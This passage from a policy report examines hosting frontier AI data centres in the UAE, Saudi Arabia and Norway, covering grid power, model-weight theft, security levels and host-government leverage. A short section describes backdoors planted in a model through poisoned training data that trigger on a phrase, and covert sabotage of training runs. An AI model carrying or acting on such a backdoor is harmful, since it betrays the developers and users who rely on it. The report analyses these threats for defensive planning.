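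The battery and panel sizes are reasonable. The batteries could supply 1 GW for about 19 hours, several hours longer than Abu Dhabi's longest night. To deliver 24 GWh a day and cover battery losses, the panels need the equivalent of about five hours at full output, which a clear day normally provides. During several days of dust or cloud, the grid's gas plants would have to make up the shortfall. The project's constant 1 GW output remains a design claim until it has run for a year.

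One constant gigawatt would not quite supply the full Stargate UAE cluster, because cooling and losses would raise the demand from its 1 GW of computers to between 1.15 and 1.35 GW. Together with TAQA's gas plant, the Masdar project could comfortably supply the cluster if other data centres did not need the same power. A 5 GW campus would need several more projects of this size. EWEC is planning for 35 GW of solar by 2035, according to The National's *EWEC targets 45 per cent cut in carbon emissions* (2026). Warner's *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (2026) reports that the emirate has set aside almost $82 billion for its grid over the next decade.

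Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan on a larger scale. By 2030, it aims to get about half of its electricity from renewables and have roughly 48 GWh of batteries. Humain's lower target of 1.9 GW of computers would draw about 2.4 GW at a PUE of 1.25. Supplying this around the clock with Masdar's mix of panels and batteries would take 45 GWh of storage, nearly all of the national battery target. Humain will therefore almost certainly depend on conventional plants at night. Another company, DataVolt, has proposed a 1.5 GW site at Oxagon that would run entirely on renewable energy, with a first phase due by 2028, but this too is still only a plan.

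### Sudden swings from training

A large training run can disturb a grid even if the grid has enough power. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. During these pauses, the power draw of an NVIDIA H100 falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). It rises again when the next round of calculation begins, and the cycle may repeat for weeks.

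Power plants have to match demand at every moment. If demand falls faster than they can respond, the grid's frequency and voltage leave their safe range, and automatic equipment may disconnect customers or generators. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compares AI data centres to steel mills, with "very fast, very large ramps" in demand.

If all the computers in the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster worked on one run and their power fell by 80%, Abu Dhabi's grid would lose 800 MW of demand almost at once. That is about 5% of the 2022 summer peak, but over 10% of the 7.7 GW low point in demand. The danger from swings is therefore greatest in the cool months, even though the grid has the most spare capacity then. The 800 MW figure is a worst case, since some equipment keeps drawing power during pauses in the run and operators can install buffers.

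Smaller swings in load can also do damage if they come at the wrong rhythm. The long steel shaft that joins a turbine to its generator can twist slightly back and forth, and repeated load changes can strengthen the twisting. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that this can endanger generators. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that data centre load on the network of Dominion, a Virginia utility, oscillated nearly 15 times a second in 2022–2023.

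Engineers have several remedies for sudden swings in power demand. *EasyRider* describes a power supply built for AI racks that turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Large batteries can absorb swings for a whole site, and EWEC is buying a 400 MW battery to provide reserves for the grid. A stronger link to neighbouring countries, due by early 2027, would let the UAE exchange up to about 3.5 GW. None of these measures is unusually difficult in the Gulf, but they have to be specified and tested before the computers start.

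If Stargate UAE mainly answers customers' requests, its load should be steadier than it would be during training, because the requests do not all arrive at once. The grid operator cannot rely on that, since the same chips can switch to training. A utility might notice such a switch from the larger power swings, unless buffers smoothed them out.

### Would the full campus use a quarter of national demand?

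Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reported that the planned campus could consume power equivalent to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. National demand was 173 TWh in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie report that Chambers cites. Zanon's claim is correct if the whole campus, including cooling, draws 5 GW every hour of the year, which adds up to 43.8 TWh, or 25% of national demand.

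The 5 GW is more likely to be the IT load. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* gives a planned total of 2.5 million NVIDIA chips. Dividing 5 GW among them gives 2 kW per chip, about what a GB300 rack uses per GPU before any cooling outside the rack. Cooling and losses would then add to the 5 GW, but data centres rarely run at full power all year.

| Assumptions for the 5 GW campus | Yearly use | Share of 2025 UAE demand |
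|---|---|---|
| 5 GW in total, always at full power | 43.8 TWh | 25% |
| 5 GW of IT load, PUE 1.18, always at full power | 51.7 TWh | 30% |
| 5 GW of IT load, PUE 1.35, always at full power | 59.1 TWh | 34% |
| 5 GW of IT load, PUE 1.18, at 70% of full power on average | 36.2 TWh | 21% |

A quarter is a fair rough figure, but comparing the campus with the national total understates how hard it would be to supply. Abu Dhabi emirate generates about 100 TWh a year, and would have to generate between a third and three-fifths more to supply the campus on its own. At full power and a PUE of 1.18, the campus would draw 5.9 GW, or 36% of the emirate's 2022 peak demand.

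Wood Mackenzie expects all the UAE's data centres to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. The 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster alone would use about 7.2 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.18 and 70% of full power. The forecast is either too low or assumes that most of the cluster will open late or stand idle.

The revision that The Straits Times reported would likely spread the campus across the country. This would put less strain on any one set of power lines and substations, but it would not reduce the energy the campus needs.

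## How a foreign site changes the risk of stolen model weights

Every site that serves a model needs a copy of its weights. Copies in Abu Dhabi or Narvik are in addition to those in the United States, so each foreign site adds a place where the weights could be stolen. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into sites across the country would also mean more buildings to guard.

States are the most dangerous thieves of model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders as threats to sites that train frontier models. At a foreign site, the thief could be the host state or a third country, such as China or Russia, whose agents may find it easier to work there than in the United States.

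### What a thief could take

A site that only runs a model for customers holds the finished weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The computing would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output at 2024 prices. The thief might also be able to work out the model's architecture from the weights.

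A site that trains models holds more sensitive material than one that only runs them. During training, the computers regularly save the weights so that the run can resume after a breakdown. A copy saved late in training is nearly as useful as the finished model, and a thief with enough chips could complete the training. The site may also hold training data, code and the results of experiments.

The code and results can reveal the developer's methods, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate target. The paper reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind could cut the compute it needs to an eighth by stealing the methods. Methods are also harder to contain than weights, because they can leak through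 a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Keeping training at home protects most of these secrets but not the finished weights. The Atlantic Council's *Advancing US national security through Middle East AI negotiations* notes that thieves can take weights during inference as well as training. Weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so stealing a model from a site that only serves customers also exposes part of that secret.

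Research inference is easy to move abroad, but it often uses the newest, unreleased models, which a rival would most like to have.

### Tampering with a model during training

Someone with access to a training site could also change the model. An attacker could plant a backdoor by adding training examples that teach the model to behave badly in response to a particular phrase and normally the rest of the time. An attacker who controlled the machines could alter the weights directly or covertly sabotage the training run.

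*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists data poisoning and insider sabotage among the main threats. It also describes defective chips that give wrong results without any error message. A developer that found such errors at a foreign site might struggle to tell sabotage from a manufacturing fault.

Finished weights are easier to check for tampering than weights still in training. The developer can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before sending them and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy abroad. If anyone has changed a single number, the two will differ. This does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no correct copy to compare them with. The developer could repeat some of the steps at home, but that takes compute, and small rounding differences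 between machines can make the results hard to compare.

Malicious training data is a problem at domestic sites too, since much of the data comes from outside the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have screened it, but acknowledges that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's additions. A foreign site adds the risk that someone there changes the data after it has been screened.

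### Which attacks depend on location

RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and found real cases of most of them. It did not compare domestic and foreign sites, so the last column below is an inference from what each kind of attack requires.

| RAND's category | What it includes | Effect of a foreign location |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting flaws in software | Little |
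| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff, cracking passwords | Little, though more people may have passwords |
| Undermining access control | Flaws or hidden backdoors in login systems | Little |
| Bypassing the main defences | Configuration mistakes, less secure extra copies | Some, because each site adds a copy |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in AI software, imitating a model from its answers | Little |
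| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment | Large, because the host controls nearby land and cables |
| Physical access | Hidden devices, break-ins, military takeover | Large |
| Supply chain | Compromised equipment, code or vendors | Large for buildings, power and cooling, smaller for chips and code |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted job applicants | Large |

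A hacker can attack a server in Abu Dhabi over the internet much as they would one in Texas, because both run similar software with the same flaws. An attacker can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it many questions and training another model on the replies.

Location matters most in four categories, which contain 18 of the 38 attacks. RAND's experts also disagreed most about these categories, partly because few attackers use these methods and academics seldom study them. How much risk a foreign site adds therefore depends on the attacks for which the evidence is weakest.

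A host country can use construction to spy. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. It eventually tore down the top floors and rebuilt them with American workers and materials. A data centre has far more equipment than an embassy, and over 5,000 people were working on Stargate UAE in December 2025. The UAE, unlike the Soviet Union, is a partner of the United States, but some of those workers could be secretly working for another country.

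Suppliers raise a similar problem, because a state-backed landlord in Abu Dhabi may choose the transformers and cooling controls that a developer could choose for itself at home. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components, partly through conditions on export licences.

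The host country's intelligence service has advantages that no foreign service has. It can watch the site from neighbouring land, tap cables with the telephone company's help, and put pressure on employees whose visas its government controls. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for developers based in a country whose intelligence services have carried out operations within its borders. The warning concerns the developer's home country, but the same reasoning applies to a foreign site.

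### Security levels and where developers stand

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
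| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

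Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 has to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state that would otherwise have to spend tens of billions on chips might consider that a good price for a frontier model.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several groups have since tried to work out what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's draft, but their contributions do not commit their companies to it.

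The draft cuts the protected network off from all outside networks, so the site can train models and run them for the developer's own staff but cannot serve the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for inference that engineers could build now with proven technology. The design uses one-way data links and fixed software, and allows few people inside. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services but accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for most other uses. Neither design would let OpenAI serve ChatGPT to the public from Abu Dhabi at SL5.

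Official standards are at an earlier stage. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centre security (NIST, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published the same month, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the staff, the supply chain and the controls for power and cooling to other work, though a foreign location matters most in those areas.

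Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. For the weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because a developer that kept them alone might fall behind.

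In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it does not require protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and may now have stronger defences. But a foreign site makes such insiders more likely, which increases the risk of theft for any developer whose standard does not cover them.

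### Limiting how fast data can leave

To steal weights over a network, a thief has to move a lot of data. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and about six months at 1 Mbit/s.

A cap on outgoing traffic gives the security team time to notice the theft and cut the connection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, because an attacker who took over the site's software could switch off a software limit. If the cap is low enough, it protects the weights even when nobody notices the attack.

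The cap also has to leave room for the site's normal output. If a model writes 100 words a second for each of a million customers, at six bytes a word, it sends out 4.8 Gbit/s. With a cap at that rate, a thief could send out the 2 terabytes of weights in 56 minutes. A research team running 1,000 such streams needs only 4.8 Mbit/s, which would stretch the theft to 39 days. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the site's necessary output.

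RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thinking them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each side may be right about a different kind of site. A large site that serves customers can still benefit from capping each rack's data rate separately. If the million customers were spread over 1,000 racks, each rack would need only 4.8 Mbit/s, and a thief who wanted the weights quickly would have to control many racks at once.

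A cap on network transfers does not stop a person from carrying out a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes. The SL5 draft would require some drives to leave the building anyway, because transfers too large for the cap go on encrypted physical media. A developer that followed the draft would send each new model from Texas to a foreign site by courier. It probably could not use both sites for one training run, because they would have to exchange far too much data.

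### Confidential computing and physical attacks

A stolen drive is useless if the weights on it are encrypted and the thief does not have the key. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the key has to reach the site. With confidential computing, the key goes only to a protected part of the processor, called a secure enclave, which the machine's operating system cannot read. Before sending the key, the developer requests an attestation, which is a statement of the machine's hardware and software. The processor signs the attestation with its own secret key, which makes it hard to fake. In principle, G42 could own every machine at Stargate UAE without being able to read OpenAI's weights.

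RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next big step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. In late 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that broke the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must control the operating system and spend about three minutes attaching a small, cheap device to the server's memory. The attack affects NVIDIA's AI chips because their attestation relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside them.

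Intel and AMD say their confidential computing products are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access, according to SecurityWeek. That limit is reasonable for a server in its owner's guarded building, but at a foreign site the landlord's technicians may have physical access to the machines and control their operating systems. Confidential computing therefore protects weights much better from a remote hacker than from a dishonest host.

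The protection also depends on the chip generation. The GB300 racks planned for Abu Dhabi use NVIDIA's own processors, so TEE.fail does not apply to them directly. But NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin as its first generation with confidential computing across a whole rack, so the GB300s may lack it. If so, Microsoft's Vera Rubin chips in Narvik will have better protection than OpenAI's first chips in Abu Dhabi, where the host is harder to trust.

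Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block the rest of the machine from reading their memory, whatever software the machine runs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, relies on the main processor for this. They also point out that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Chip designers take years to develop new security features, so buyers who want them for a site opening in 2029 have to ask now.

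### Tamper alarms, vetting and American enclaves

Chips have to decrypt data to work on it, so Thiergart and colleagues also want them to detect tampering and, where necessary, erase their secrets. This would make attacks like TEE.fail harder, but false alarms could interrupt service. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour. So technicians often open machines and replace parts, which gives a dishonest technician many ordinary reasons to touch the hardware. The operator would have to record who opened each machine, and inspect or destroy parts that leave the site.

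The choice of technicians therefore matters. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels and, for the top two, requires interviews with the employee and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not go in alone. The task force does not know whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top state operation, even with these rules, and suggests that developers may need help from their government.

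Vetting staff is harder abroad. Most people who live in the UAE are foreigners, so an American company may have to check records in several countries whose governments have no reason to help. It could bring staff from the United States at a higher cost, but the host government would still decide on their visas. A background check also gives little information about pressure that begins after someone has moved to the country with their family.

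Some controls against weight theft work at any site, at home or abroad. In 2024 Anthropic planned to require approval from several people for access to its weights, grant that access only temporarily, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. These measures limit what a bribed employee can do alone. They work less well against a technician employed by the data centre's landlord, who could attack the hardware without logging in to the developer's system.

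An American company could rely less on the landlord by running a separate, locked part of the site with its own guards and technicians. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, proposes tying model weights to secure enclaves in the chips, tracking what the chips are used for, and adding clauses that withdraw benefits if the host breaks the rules. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, so they may already have some of this control.

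A locked area would make bribery and secret entry harder, but the host country would still control the land, the electricity and the cables outside. An embassy has some protection under international law that a company's server room lacks. Even American guards could not keep out the host's police or army for long. The host's courts might also order the company to hand over data. A good system would erase the encryption keys before anyone who forced their way in could reach them.

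The surest protection is to keep the newest weights at home and serve older or smaller models abroad. If the compute needed to match a given model still halves every eight months, someone who steals a model two years after its training saves only about an eighth of the compute originally used to train it. But customers in the host country might object to an inferior model. If Emirati data had to stay in the country, this policy would also break Larry Ellison's promise to give the UAE the most advanced models.

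Developers can keep unreleased models at home more easily than released ones, since no customers use them. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be the ones that developers use internally to automate AI research. If they are right, a developer could serve the public from Abu Dhabi and keep its most valuable weights in the United States. But it would then have to run its research inference at home too, even though that is one of the easiest workloads to move abroad.

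### How much easier is theft abroad?

In 2024 Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that developers who built abroad should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure. Konstantin Pilz thought it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. Neither put a number on the difference, and both spoke before the plans for Stargate UAE were public.

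Pilz's point is stronger for some host countries than for others. In Norway, American agencies can work with an allied intelligence service. The UAE is also a security partner, but its government is closely tied to the company that owns the site. The United States would depend on that government to investigate a theft, even if the suspect worked for the company.

One counterargument is that domestic sites are poorly protected too, so a thief who can get the weights from California over the internet has little reason to bribe a technician in Abu Dhabi. An analysis by the security company Lava Labs, described in SecurityWeek, warns that ordinary data centre designs are unsuitable for AI and that new sites often use processors with weaker isolation because GPUs are scarce. RAND points to serious breaches at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies.

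A new site can also have better security than an old one. Shielded rooms, separate networks and controlled entrances are much cheaper to include in the plans than to add later, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot install the slowest parts of SL5 at short notice. But this advantage applies to new sites in any country. A developer could build the same secure data centre in Texas, where it would not have to worry about a host country's intelligence service. Building abroad improves security only if the realistic alternative at home is an older building, or if the US government demands more security as a condition of exporting the chips.

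There does not appear to be a public case of anyone stealing frontier weights from a foreign data centre. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French developer Mistral. Both models leaked through people who had received copies legitimately. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that foreign sites are safe, because the largest are not running yet and experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of top state attacks.

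How much risk a foreign site adds also depends on how well the developer protects its weights at home. Suppose thieves have a 30% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer's American systems, and a foreign site adds a separate 10% chance. The total risk is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. If the developer cuts the American risk to 2%, the same foreign site raises the total to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12%, which is about six times the risk without it. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that the security of foreign sites will matter more as developers get better at keeping hackers out at home.

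## What a host government can do with a data centre on its soil

The host government sets the taxes, oversees the grid and commands the police, so it can act openly, whereas a thief has to get into a data centre unnoticed. The government also has leverage over the developer, because a company that has spent years finding power for a site cannot leave quickly.

### From higher taxes to seizure

The table lists a host government's main options, from mildest to most severe. The response times are rough estimates based on what each reply would involve.

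| Measure | What the host gains | What the host loses | How fast the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes, slower permits | Money or concessions | Some future investment | Years, if it has to find power elsewhere |
| Power rationing | Electricity for other users, quick pressure | Electricity sales, and rent if a local company owns the chips | Minutes to redirect customers, months to replace the capacity |
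| Orders to disclose data or give access | Customers' data, perhaps model weights | The trust of other foreign customers | Minutes to erase keys, months to fight in court |
| Ban on moving equipment out | Chips that stay in the country | Deliveries of newer chips | At once for new deliveries, perhaps never for the old chips |
| Taking control of the operating company | A working site with trained staff | The developer's software support and new models | Minutes to cut remote access, years in court |
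| Seizure | Buildings and chips | Foreign investment and the goodwill of the home state | Minutes to cut remote access, years of arbitration |

A developer will usually pay a higher tax rather than move. In the earlier example, six months without electricity cost a 1 GW site as much as an extra $68 per MWh for five years. If moving would leave the developer's hardware idle for six months, the host could add nearly that much to the power price before leaving made financial sense. A contract can fix the price, but the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American company would normally have to enforce its contract through commercial arbitration. Arbitration can take years, and the racks lose their value in about four years.

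Cutting the power works faster. At the UAE price of $77 per MWh, a 1 GW site at full power buys about $1.8 million of electricity a day. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, its computing capacity would rent for about $44 million a day. A state utility could therefore do the tenant great harm while losing little revenue. But if a company close to the government owns the chips, as G42 probably does in Abu Dhabi, that company may lose the rent. In a hot summer, the government could present the cut as ordinary grid management, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

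Kazakhstan's treatment of bitcoin miners shows how quickly a host's priorities can change when power runs short. Many miners moved their specialised chips there in 2021, when China banned mining, and by August the country had about 18% of the world's mining capacity. In January 2022 it introduced a special levy on the miners' electricity, and during a winter shortage the grid operator cut them off. Miners were unpopular and some operated illegally, so a project that the government sponsors should fare better.

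Russia is the best recent example of a host keeping expensive foreign equipment. In March 2022, when sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft, Russia let its airlines re-register and keep more than 400 of them, worth about $10 billion. Airliners need foreign parts and maintenance, much as AI chips do, yet Russian airlines kept most of these planes flying by smuggling parts and stripping other aircraft. Russia had little left to lose because it had already lost access to Western aviation. The UAE would lose far more by seizing American chips, at least while it still expects to receive new ones.

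### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Allied democracies also take control of foreign-owned companies. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister acted against it under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Dutch government (2025) cited concerns that the chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

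The order allowed the minister to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. A similar order against a data centre would stop the owner from shipping its chips home.

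Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, lost control of the company the next day. Members of Nexperia's board petitioned an Amsterdam company court, which that same day suspended the chief executive, appointed an independent director and put Wingtech's shares into administration, according to the law firm CMS. The government says it had no part in the court's decisions.

China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side therefore controlled a company that could not deliver most of its products. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, citing China's steps to restore supplies.

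Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the Dutch court ordered an investigation into mismanagement at the company and upheld the chief executive's suspension (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions*, 2026). The voting rights on Wingtech's shares stayed under independent administration, according to Nexperia (2026). A Dongguan court has since frozen about $300 million of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

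On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors. It ordered Wingtech not to interfere or face fines totalling up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech accuses the officials of expropriation and will appeal. The officials deny this and say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake. They also say Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the group.

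After a year of dispute, each side holds roughly the part of Nexperia on its own territory. If Norway imposed a similar order in Narvik, it would get the buildings, the chips and some of the staff, but Microsoft could still withhold its software and new models. An American owner is also much less likely to face such an order, since much of the dispute was about Nexperia's ties to China. But the speed should worry any foreign owner, because Wingtech had already been without its voting rights for eleven days when the Dutch government announced its order on 12 October.

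### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why hosts often change the terms after a company has invested, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his argument. Before it invests, a company can choose between countries, which compete by offering good terms. Once it has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot take it away, and the host can hold the investment hostage. Over time local firms also learn the business, so the host needs the company less. The government raises taxes, adds conditions and may finally expropriate the site.

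The theory fits the wave of nationalisations in mining and oil in the early 1970s, but it fits factories much less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power could shift to the host government where technology was mature. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, the company lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it.

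Foxconn estimates that racks account for up to $32 billion of the $47 billion cost of a 1 GW data centre. At the upper figure, if the racks lose their value evenly over four years and everything else keeps its value, the host could seize assets worth $47 billion on opening day, $31 billion after two years and $15 billion after four. A copper mine, by contrast, can stay valuable for decades. To keep the data centre competitive, someone has to fill it with new chips every few years, and the developer can choose each time whether to stay. Kobrin's result suggests that this should keep much of the bargaining power with the developer and its suppliers.

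However, chips that are already installed would keep working after a dispute begins. Meta reported about 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory while it trained a model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days in 2024. If every such fault had ruined a chip, about 8% would have failed in a year. At that rate, a host that seized a site and got no spares would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. The installed software would keep running too, although the host would need skilled staff and would miss security updates. The need for foreign repairs is therefore a weak defence against a government that wants the chips for only a year or two.

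To leave, the developer would also need to find a gigawatt of power elsewhere. If that is still hard in four years, when the developer has to decide where to put its next chips, the host can raise its price.

In Abu Dhabi, part of Vernon's argument may apply in reverse. If G42 owns the chips, the Emirati side has sunk most of the money and needs a tenant that can use them. OpenAI could then demand better terms as the chips age, unless it has promised to pay for their full life.

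Companies have also protected themselves by building alliances. When Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971, according to Eden and colleagues, Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had allies inside and outside the country. Anaconda had no such allies in Chile and received nothing. Companies can also spread their sites across several countries, but this works only if no country holds too much of the total.

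### What share is too much?

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for customers and 40 for research. It adds 5 units a month, keeping the share of its compute in the host country constant. Then the host government cuts off every site on its territory.

| | 15% in the host country | 50% in the host country |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left | 85 units | 50 units |
| Left for research after serving customers | 25 units instead of 40 | None |
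| Customer demand it cannot serve | None | 10 of 60 units |
| Time to replace the lost compute elsewhere | 3.5 months | 20 months |

At 15%, the developer loses over a third of its research capacity for a few months, but it can still serve every customer and refuse the host's demands. At 50%, it has to stop all research, still can't meet a sixth of customer demand, and needs 20 months to recover. It would probably give in to almost any demand from the host that would do it less damage.

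Moving from 15% to 50% multiplies the rent the host gives up by 3.3, but makes the developer's recovery time nearly six times as long. Carrying out the threat therefore does more harm, and the host loses less rent relative to that harm.

OpenAI is closer to the first case. If its American Stargate sites reach 9 GW and it uses all of the 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, the UAE will host 10% of the combined capacity. If OpenAI took the whole 5 GW campus, the share would be 36%. Both shares would be lower if they included the compute OpenAI rents elsewhere.

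A foreign site's share of total compute can understate the danger, because it might be the only site large enough for the next training run, or the only one where some customers can legally keep their data. At Nexperia, the critical plant only assembled and tested chips, but most of the company's products had to pass through it.

### Orders to hand over data

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can demand data from a company without passing a new law. The UAE's 2021 data protection law does not cover government bodies or personal data that security and judicial authorities hold. UAE prosecutors can also order searches and seize evidence. Saudi Arabia's data protection law allows a company to disclose personal data when a public body requests it for security purposes. Model weights are not normally personal data, so the limits in these laws would do little to protect them.

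A company would also find it much harder to refuse in either Gulf state than in Norway, because neither has courts that reliably overrule its security agencies. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has its own English-language common-law courts, which are useful in commercial disputes, but federal criminal law still applies there.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both demanded access to encrypted messages before. In August 2010 the UAE announced that it would block BlackBerry's email and messaging services from 11 October, because the encrypted messages went to servers abroad, where its security agencies could not read them. Saudi Arabia threatened a similar ban. The UAE dropped its plan three days before the deadline and said the services now met its rules, but nobody published the terms.

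Britain made a comparable demand in early 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of building a way in, and the US government pressed Britain to back down. A developer could similarly withdraw its newest model from the host country, unless it had already promised to provide it.

A government order for access to model weights works only if someone can comply with it. If the encryption keys stay in the United States, managers in Abu Dhabi could truthfully tell the police that they cannot decrypt the weights. The police might arrest them anyway, and the developer would have to choose between giving up the weights and leaving its staff in custody.

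### Data embassies and the Saudi hub law

A data embassy is an area of a data centre in one country that remains, by agreement, under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission. A 2018 law in Bahrain places data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres under the law of the customer's own country.

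The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies" where foreign governments and firms would control their data and systems under their own laws, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment in April 2025. The draft provides for three kinds of hub: a private hub that a foreign government uses alone, an extended hub that a company operates under an agreement with that government, and a virtual hub where the law of an approved foreign state governs customers' content. An American developer would probably need an extended or virtual hub. CSIS still described the Saudi and Emirati schemes as proposals in early 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. A developer should not rely on the draft for legal protection until Saudi Arabia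 publishes a final law and signs an agreement with the United States.

Such an agreement would help against routine requests from police, courts and regulators. It would also mean that a host government making demands on the company was breaking a promise to the US government, which is a more serious step. But it could not physically stop a determined government. Estonia can accept that risk because it keeps backups in Luxembourg and would still have the originals if Luxembourg closed the site. A developer has more to fear because it cannot take back weights once someone has copied them.

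### Gulf funds as shareholders

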